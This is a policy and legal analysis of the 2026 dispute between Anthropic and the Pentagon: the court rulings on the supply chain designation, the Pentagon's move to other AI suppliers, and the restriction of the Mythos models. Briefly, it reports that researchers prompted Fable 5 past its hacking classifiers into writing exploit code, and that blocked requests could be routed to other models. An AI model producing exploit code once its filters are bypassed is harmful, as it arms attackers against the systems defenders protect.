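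Thayer (2026) makes the government's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic could answer that an "any lawful use" term also creates uncertainty, because lawyers often disagree about what the law allows. But under that term the government's own lawyers would decide, at least until a court disagreed.

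Even if all of this is true, it shows only that the Pentagon should stop buying Claude. To justify a designation, the Pentagon had to explain why ending its own contract would not be enough. Its best argument was that Claude also reaches the military inside other contractors' products, where the Pentagon may have no contract with Anthropic to cancel. The District Court replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

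### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's first reason for the restrictions was reliability. Language models make mistakes, and they make more serious ones when they act for long periods without supervision. A missile strike on the wrong building, unlike a bad summary, cannot be corrected afterward. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it feared that a model used for surveillance would collect more about Americans than its user intended.

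The Pentagon could answer that it has tested weapons for much longer than Anthropic has existed. A supplier that doubts its product can warn the customer and refuse to guarantee the results, and the customer can decide whether to take the risk. That would be a good answer if the customer bore all the risk, but civilians would bear much of it. Still, a restriction based on reliability should include a test for when to lift it, or it can remain in force after the model has become reliable enough.

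Anthropic's concern about surveillance applied even to a model that made no mistakes, because profiling millions of people accurately would harm their privacy more than doing it badly. The strongest objection is again that Congress and the courts should set such limits. Another developer might use the same freedom to forbid uses that most voters support, such as helping to arm an ally. Amodei defended the restriction by arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. That may be true, but it is usually a reason to change the law, and the restriction would have bound only Anthropic's own customers.

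In court, Anthropic mostly argued that the government had punished it for speaking. The best evidence for this came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", though a press campaign has little to do with the chance that a model contains a hidden flaw. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

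But the government can also point to the chronology. Hegseth had demanded the "any lawful use" term from every supplier in January, and he threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic might have received the same treatment if it had refused without speaking to the press. Still, the threat came after Amodei's essay and interview, so the dates are inconclusive.

The government's later arguments made its motives harder to explain. Hegseth had implied that the problem would disappear if Anthropic signed, but government lawyers argued in court that the company might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If that was the danger, signing would not have removed it. A defender of the Pentagon could say that signing would have shown good faith, but agreeing to a clause is weak evidence that a suspected saboteur can be trusted.

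### The two statutes

The Pentagon based its finding on two laws with similar purposes but different wording. Both let it exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts, but only after the secretary finds in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
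| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The heads of federal agencies |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
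| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that foreign agents and other hostile groups might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The law gives suppliers few procedural rights but imposes checks inside the government. The secretary has to consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less severe measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

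The 2018 law formally gives the supplier more protection, because the agency must normally give it notice and a chance to respond before acting. But an agency head who finds the matter urgent can act first and hear the supplier afterwards. Neither statute lets the Pentagon control what its contractors buy for their other work.

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to the § 3252 designation and to the orders of 27 February. At a hearing in March, Pentagon lawyers told her that the designation was a response to Anthropic's attempt to limit the military's use of its models, not to its open opposition (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She did not accept that explanation, and on 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure until the court can decide the case, because she thought Anthropic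 was likely to win.

The injunction suspended the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin (2026) wrote that the department could move to other suppliers by lawful means. She delayed the injunction for a week so the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for a stay. GSA put Anthropic back on its purchasing schedule and on USAi.

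In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. In her view, the statute covers hidden acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier does not become an adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Otherwise, the secretary could designate almost any supplier he found difficult to deal with.

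The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. In its notices to Congress, it asserted that no less severe measure would work but did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, so the official negotiating with Anthropic had also judged the risk it posed. The department replied that a reorganisation had made Michael's office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but Lin noted that nobody had changed the regulation.

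She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Nearly every document supporting the designation was dated after Hegseth announced it, the government had changed its account of the danger, and Michael had kept seeking a contract. By April the White House was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. The court found no evidence to explain why officials wanted such help from a company they suspected of sabotage.

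Lin applied a two-stage test to the free speech claim. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that it had not proved this, because the insults in the two posts and the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum pointed to the company's public criticism as a motive.

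She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to due process by damaging its reputation and removing its right to compete for federal work without first telling it the reasons or hearing its answer. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court had required advance notice where the government could not show a specific need for haste.

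The ban on Anthropic's commercial dealings with contractors was the easiest part of the case to decide. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined because he had never withdrawn the order.

Lin cancelled the designation and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the president's order. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none at all. I find her ruling most convincing on the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond what was needed to protect military software. Her conclusion about motive is less certain, because Anthropic refused the contract and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement.

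### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On 8 April, by contrast, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. They compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. However, the decision only settled who should bear the risk until the court ruled on the case, which the judges agreed to hear quickly.

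As a result, agencies outside the Pentagon could buy Claude again in April, while the Pentagon could keep removing it. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Anthropic did not dispute that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority relied on this fact. That training had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The disagreement over the recent military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The two judges thought this amply supported finding a risk, and they gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security.

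The result depended on the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile actors. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade association that supported the company, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the Pentagon had to consider "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

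Henderson read the same list and reached the opposite conclusion. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her view rests on the ordinary principle of interpretation that a general word at the end of a list usually covers things like those before it. She also pointed out that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes would be certain to "manipulate" the product.

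The majority's reading has some support in the wording, because Congress wrote "an adversary" in the earlier statute and "any person" in § 4713, which suggests that a supplier need not be an enemy to pose a risk. But a person who is not an enemy can still act deceitfully, for instance for money, so the change does not show that Congress meant to cover open disagreement over a contract. Henderson's reading gives the list a clearer purpose, while the majority's gives officials more freedom to deal with a product that fails them for innocent reasons.

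On the constitutional questions, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. It also found the procedure fair, because the department had promptly told the company its reasons and then let it contest them. "Promptly" seems generous, since Anthropic waited about two weeks for the determination and did not tell the court until 4 June that it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider.

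The courts can define a supply chain risk differently without contradicting each other, because the statutes use different words. They also considered different technical questions. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model the Pentagon was already running, while the appeals court found that the company's training could make Claude refuse a task. Both findings are correct, and the second would also apply to OpenAI's and Google's models, although the majority also relied on the contract dispute, which was specific to Anthropic.

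The courts' rulings on speech are harder to reconcile. Lin had more evidence of anger to explain because she considered the president's and Hegseth's posts as well as the formal finding, but both courts were judging essentially the same decision of 3 March. If a company says publicly why it rejects a contract term, the D.C. Circuit's approach treats the government's reaction as a response to the rejection. Under Lin's approach, a court considers whether the government was reacting to the company's explanation.

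### Appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few requests for a full-court rehearing, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances.

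The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October. The Ninth Circuit had put it on hold at the government's request until the D.C. Circuit case ended, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too. The Clearinghouse's summary, last revised on 19 October, mentions no such appeal, but the government still had a week left of the 60 days allowed for filing one.

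### What the government may do when a supplier refuses a term

The government may always buy from another developer. Both sides accepted this throughout, and Lin's orders protect that right. The Pentagon can let a contract expire or cancel it under its terms, and it can insist on "any lawful use" in every new contract. It had started replacing Claude in military systems long before the courts finished with the case.

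For now, the Pentagon may also exclude Anthropic under § 4713. The Congressional Research Service concluded in October that the department could continue to enforce its order to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The department can also forbid contractors to use Claude in their military work, but not in their other work, so a company that makes both missiles and airliners could keep using Claude for the airliners.

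The California judgment would do little to protect the next supplier from this. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's ruling, and this one concerns § 3252, which the government can avoid by using only § 4713. Every challenge under § 4713 goes to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling is binding unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. The Pentagon therefore has little reason to rely on the older § 3252 in a similar dispute.

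A government-wide ban is harder to impose. The injunction stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order against Anthropic, and another supplier could cite the case if a president announced a ban in similar language. But § 4713 is also available to agencies outside the Pentagon, and their heads could try to reach much the same result by each making a written finding. It would be hard, though, for an agency such as a housing regulator to explain why a restriction on autonomous weapons endangers its computers.

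Officials can also learn from the rulings how to make an exclusion easier to defend. The insults, the complaints about the press and the attempt to control contractors' private business hurt the Pentagon's case most in California. An agency that left these out, and wrote only that it could not rely on a product whose supplier had rejected an essential term, would give the supplier much less evidence of retaliation.

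## How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with several suppliers

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had reached a similar agreement earlier that week. The Pentagon then signed up six more companies and spent about seven months moving its classified work off Claude.

### OpenAI's terms for classified work

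OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two resemble Anthropic's. But the contract wording OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow. Most of the limits that follow refer to existing law.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting a model "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little, because existing law and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require little human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its directive. If so, that is a real protection, but the rule it preserves is fairly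 permissive.

The original wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The two parties strengthened it on 2 March, after a public backlash and protests from employees. The new wording bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance, including by buying personal data from brokers, which was one of Anthropic's main concerns. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

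The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that two phrases could weaken the surveillance ban. One applies the ban "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon is the first to interpret, and the other limits it to intentional surveillance. Suppose an analyst has a model search purchased phone records for foreign smugglers, and the model also builds profiles of the Americans the smugglers met. The Pentagon could call those profiles an incidental result of a lawful search.

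OpenAI published only excerpts of its contract, and the heavily redacted documents that The Intercept obtained add little. The table therefore compares Anthropic's demands with OpenAI's own account of the contract.

| | Anthropic's demands | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
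| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Who interprets the limits first | Anthropic, according to reports Tillipman cites | The Pentagon |
| Technical control after installation | None, as the District Court found | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards |

OpenAI relies heavily on the last row. It keeps its models in data centres rather than installing them on "edge devices" such as drones, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. That is a good argument for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for the appeals court's example of a strike that a model launches by itself, because a model in a data centre could decide to strike and send the order to the weapon.

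OpenAI would have to rely on its "safety stack" to stop such uses. This includes classifiers, programs that check what users ask and how the model answers. OpenAI can update them, and says they let it verify itself that nobody has crossed its red lines. The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto", yet it signed with OpenAI, which may be able to block individual requests as they arrive.

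Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's terms looked like an agreement instead of a constraint, and removed the fear that a supplier would disable its model during an operation. But she doubts that the safety stack is secure. If it blocks a lawful request, the published wording does not show whether the safeguard or the "any lawful use" term prevails. Hegseth's January memorandum told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. The request for "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle reported also suggests that the department wants few limits on how it uses models.

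Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, when OpenAI's classifiers block a request, the user could take it to another model on the same network. Having several suppliers makes each company's safeguards less risky for the Pentagon to accept, but also less effective.

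OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It may have more safeguards by number, but OpenAI gave up the right to forbid uses that the government considers legal, which was the most important issue in Anthropic's negotiations. In return, OpenAI received a technical means of enforcement, though outsiders cannot check how well it works.

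OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. Altman later admitted that his company's deal was "rushed" and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### The eight companies of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", although most of them do not train frontier models. The announcement did not specify what each company would supply. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, divided them into open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies. The table groups the companies according to his categories and their usual business.

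| Company | Likely contribution | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud services | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Grok models | Yes, though in the second group |
| NVIDIA | AI chips and open-weight models | No |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | No, it had released no model |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | No, its own models do not lead |
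| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | No, its own models do not lead |
| Oracle | Cloud services | No |

The eight agreements therefore gave the Pentagon three frontier developers to choose from. The cloud companies mainly give it more places to run those developers' models. Amazon, for example, sells OpenAI's models to government agencies, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

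Open-weight models could give the Pentagon more independence. Once it has a copy of the weights and a licence to use them, it can run the model behind its own filters, and the developer cannot take the model away. That would come close to the second source that the armed forces once demanded for computer chips. But the best downloadable models are well behind the leading models, and they come from Chinese companies, which the Pentagon would be very unlikely to accept as suppliers.

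Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in July why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA that had not yet published a model. A charitable explanation is that the Pentagon wanted an American open-weight supplier and was willing to wait for one. Warren also asked for the contracts, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies concessions it had denied Anthropic. The answer to that last question would help show whether Anthropic lost the work because of its terms or because officials had come to distrust it.

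The Pentagon also gave no prices or delivery dates. A spokesperson said some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation for the classified networks or some were still on an expedited path to it.

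Warren cited a newspaper report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. In theory, better alternatives give a buyer this kind of leverage. The pressure had less effect on Anthropic than it might have had on a company arguing mainly about price, and Anthropic continued its lawsuits.

### What has to change along with the model

Installing another model can be quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains why the rest of the work takes longer.

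The new model first has to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that even getting Microsoft Office installed at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. He also expected a "substantial cost", though neither he nor the Pentagon gave a public figure.

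Engineers then have to repair the software around the model. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines battlefield data and helps staff identify and manage targets. Palantir had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). A prompt that makes one model return a list of vehicles and coordinates may make another omit a field or add an explanation, which may cause the next program to fail. Palantir had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven. Its Maven contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, but that covers the whole system, and replacing one model would cost much less.

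Testing has to cover the finished system as well as the model. Suppose Claude and its replacement each make mistakes in 2 per cent of intelligence summaries, but Claude tends to confuse dates and the replacement tends to confuse people with similar names. A program that checks only dates would catch many of Claude's mistakes and few of the replacement's, and a simple comparison of the models' error rates would not reveal this difference.

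Users also have to learn where the new model goes wrong. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, because people might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected the change to be hardest on power users, who had built the most elaborate workflows.

At the start of March, the Pentagon began testing substitutes with 25 of these power users and asking which models they preferred. It was still testing in late May, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the candidates came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Experienced users notice practical problems that benchmarks miss. But the preferences of 25 people can't show how often a model makes a rare and serious error, and people sometimes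 prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

### The migration from March to October

Hegseth had allowed six months for the handover. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth transition, so the delay did not come from the company refusing to cooperate.

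Some Pentagon staff were delaying the switch away from Claude or preparing to return to it once the dispute ended, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. A chief information officer at another federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

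That was a reasonable bet in March, when a court might have reversed the designation at any time. But each new workflow that staff built on Claude in the meantime added to the number they would have to rebuild.

Maven was the most important case, and the Pentagon was expanding its role while trying to remove Claude from it. In March, the deputy defence secretary moved all oversight of Maven to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Pentagon also decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military. Maven still used Claude to analyse its data, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

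On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then the Pentagon had slightly overrun the 180-day deadline in its March order, which expired at the start of September.

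But the BBC reported in early October that Claude had still been in Maven the week before. Michael may have meant that Palantir had switched Maven's main functions away from Claude while some older tools still used it. Otherwise, one of the two accounts was wrong. He did not explain whether his 90 per cent counted systems, users or the amount of work, and the last tenth of a migration often contains the hardest cases.

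By mid-October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was saying on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes that Sankar was speaking as a supplier to the military. He was well placed to know whether Claude was still in Maven, but he also had good reason to reassure his customer. His statement may not hold for the whole department, since the National Security Agency, which is part of it, was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model in May despite the ban.

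If the migration finished in early October, it took a little over seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had predicted for certification alone. He may have been too pessimistic, since the Pentagon had already tested some of OpenAI's and xAI's technology and controls its own approval process. The Pentagon may also have saved time by shortening the reviews and accepting more risk. Public records do not show which of these happened.

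### More models on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only model, and planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude, so the Pentagon had no Anthropic model to remove from the platform. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two models joined on 31 August 2026.

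By May, Michael was calling it "irresponsible" to rely on any one partner, but the platform that most of the department could use relied on Google alone for almost nine months. This was less dangerous than relying on Claude for classified work, because a user without Gemini could usually wait or do the job another way. The Pentagon had been preparing to add ChatGPT since at least February, which suggests that adding suppliers is slow even when nobody objects to them.

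*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August, more than half of the department's workforce of about 3 million. The figure had been 1.3 million in May. Neither number measures regular use, and some people may have tried the platform only once after seeing a pop-up at launch that read "I want YOU to use AI".

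All three models can handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT offers chat, file storage and custom assistants for repeated jobs such as travel forms, and OpenAI does not train its models on the data. Grok lets users choose between faster answers and longer reasoning. Officials also want to extend the platform to classified networks, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

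### What officials think of the replacements

Michael said in September that the change had "been great". He said people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was hardly neutral, given his part in the dispute. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude if users were comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude that the Pentagon had stopped updating.

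Early complaints suggested that the replacements were worse than Claude. One contractor told Reuters in March that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted another official conceding that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. These opinions are compatible with Michael's if the replacements improved over the following six months, as models generally did in 2026.

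Officials who used GenAI.mil also gave Vincent mixed accounts. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. This official could not connect GenAI.mil to email or other software, or build agents on it.

That twelvefold difference is one person's impression, and it mostly reflects the platform's limits, so a different model under the same restrictions might be little better. The complaint about agents also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's claim in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". The official may have meant programs that carry out long tasks on their own, while the Pentagon may have been counting saved instructions for a chatbot. If so, the Pentagon could help this official more by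 improving GenAI.mil than by adding a fourth supplier.

### Whether relying on one model was a mistake

Michael described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how dependent they were on Anthropic (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). By September he was arguing that the dependence would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because troops would have been left with an inferior tool if the Pentagon's only supplier had fallen behind. The rankings of autumn 2026 support his argument, since a customer tied to any one company would have had the best model for only part of that time.

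Kahn, who called the May agreements "long overdue", adds that users who can compare several models learn faster where each one fails. That could reduce automation bias if staff compare the models and don't just pick the answer they like.

Each extra supplier also requires its own security reviews, tests, engineers and training. A backup that nobody has connected to Maven or tried in an exercise would be little use in an emergency, so the Pentagon has to keep paying for backup models it may never need. Backups still seem worthwhile for its most important systems. A small office that mainly writes reports might need only one good model and a way to export its files.

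Michael's argument supports adding OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it does not support removing Anthropic. Take the earlier bargaining example, with models worth 100 and 85 and a switching cost of 10, and add a third model worth 82. Suppose that for 3 a year the government can keep every available model connected, which cuts the cost of switching to 2. If it splits the surplus equally with its supplier, the results are as follows:

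| Arrangement | Outside option | Government ends with | After the cost of keeping models ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in use, rivals not ready | 75 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| All three ready | 83 | 91.5 | 88.5 |
| Leader excluded, other two ready | 80 | 82.5 | 79.5 |

The government gains 1 by adding suppliers but loses 9 by excluding the leader, even before the one-off cost of leaving. The price falls from 12.5 to 2.5, but the government gets a worse model. The loss depends on the leader's advantage, and would be 3 if the best model were worth only 88.

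A government that can use all three models can always decline to buy the leader's, so excluding the leader is worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit. Exclusion might keep a dangerous product out of military systems, as the Pentagon argued in court. It might also discourage other suppliers from demanding their own restrictions. The May agreements share wording on lawful use, which suggests that the Pentagon achieved at least part of this second aim.

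The Pentagon may also have exchanged dependence on Anthropic for dependence on Palantir. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, saying in March that its products would probably work with other companies' models. The easier it becomes to change models inside Maven, the less power any one developer has over the Pentagon. But the data connections, workflows and users' habits remain tied to Palantir, and none of the eight agreements gave the Pentagon an alternative to Maven.

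## Claude Mythos: the government as both customer and controller of access

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, other federal officials wanted Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model that was unavailable to most customers. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic therefore released it in April 2026 to only about 50 partners, through a cyber defence programme called Project Glasswing.

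In its earlier dealings with AI companies, the government had chosen among suppliers that were eager to sell. This time Anthropic was choosing its customers, and it was suing the government in two courts. The government's alternatives were also poor. Even in June, Anthropic maintained that no other model could match Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. But the government could control who used the model without buying it, and it did so in June.

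### Agencies that wanted Mythos

Public reports name few of the agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model in May, presumably Mythos, despite the Pentagon's ban. The White House and Anthropic had been discussing how to work together on Mythos since April. Anthropic also discussed policy on frontier models that spring with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House offices for cybersecurity and science, but those talks don't show that any of these offices used Mythos.

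On 10 June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders at other agencies had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks. The legal position was also confusing. In March a judge had suspended President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, but the Pentagon could still exclude the company as a supply chain risk. Civilian agencies were free to buy the model, but their officials might not have wanted to be the first to risk angering the president.

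Before a model probes an agency's network, someone has to authorise the search, decide which systems the model may access, and have staff ready to fix the weaknesses it finds. Waiting for guidance was risky because open-weight models were only months behind in cybersecurity, so attackers would eventually get similar tools.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. It also gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". This at least partly answered the agencies' complaint.

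A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who found a small gap in them would usually reach something harmless.

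Researchers at Amazon found such a gap when they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give the Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

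PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

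| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | General public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations | Nobody |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, approved US organisations | Controls lifted, return set for next day |
| 1 July | Access restored, talks on adding more partners | General public worldwide |

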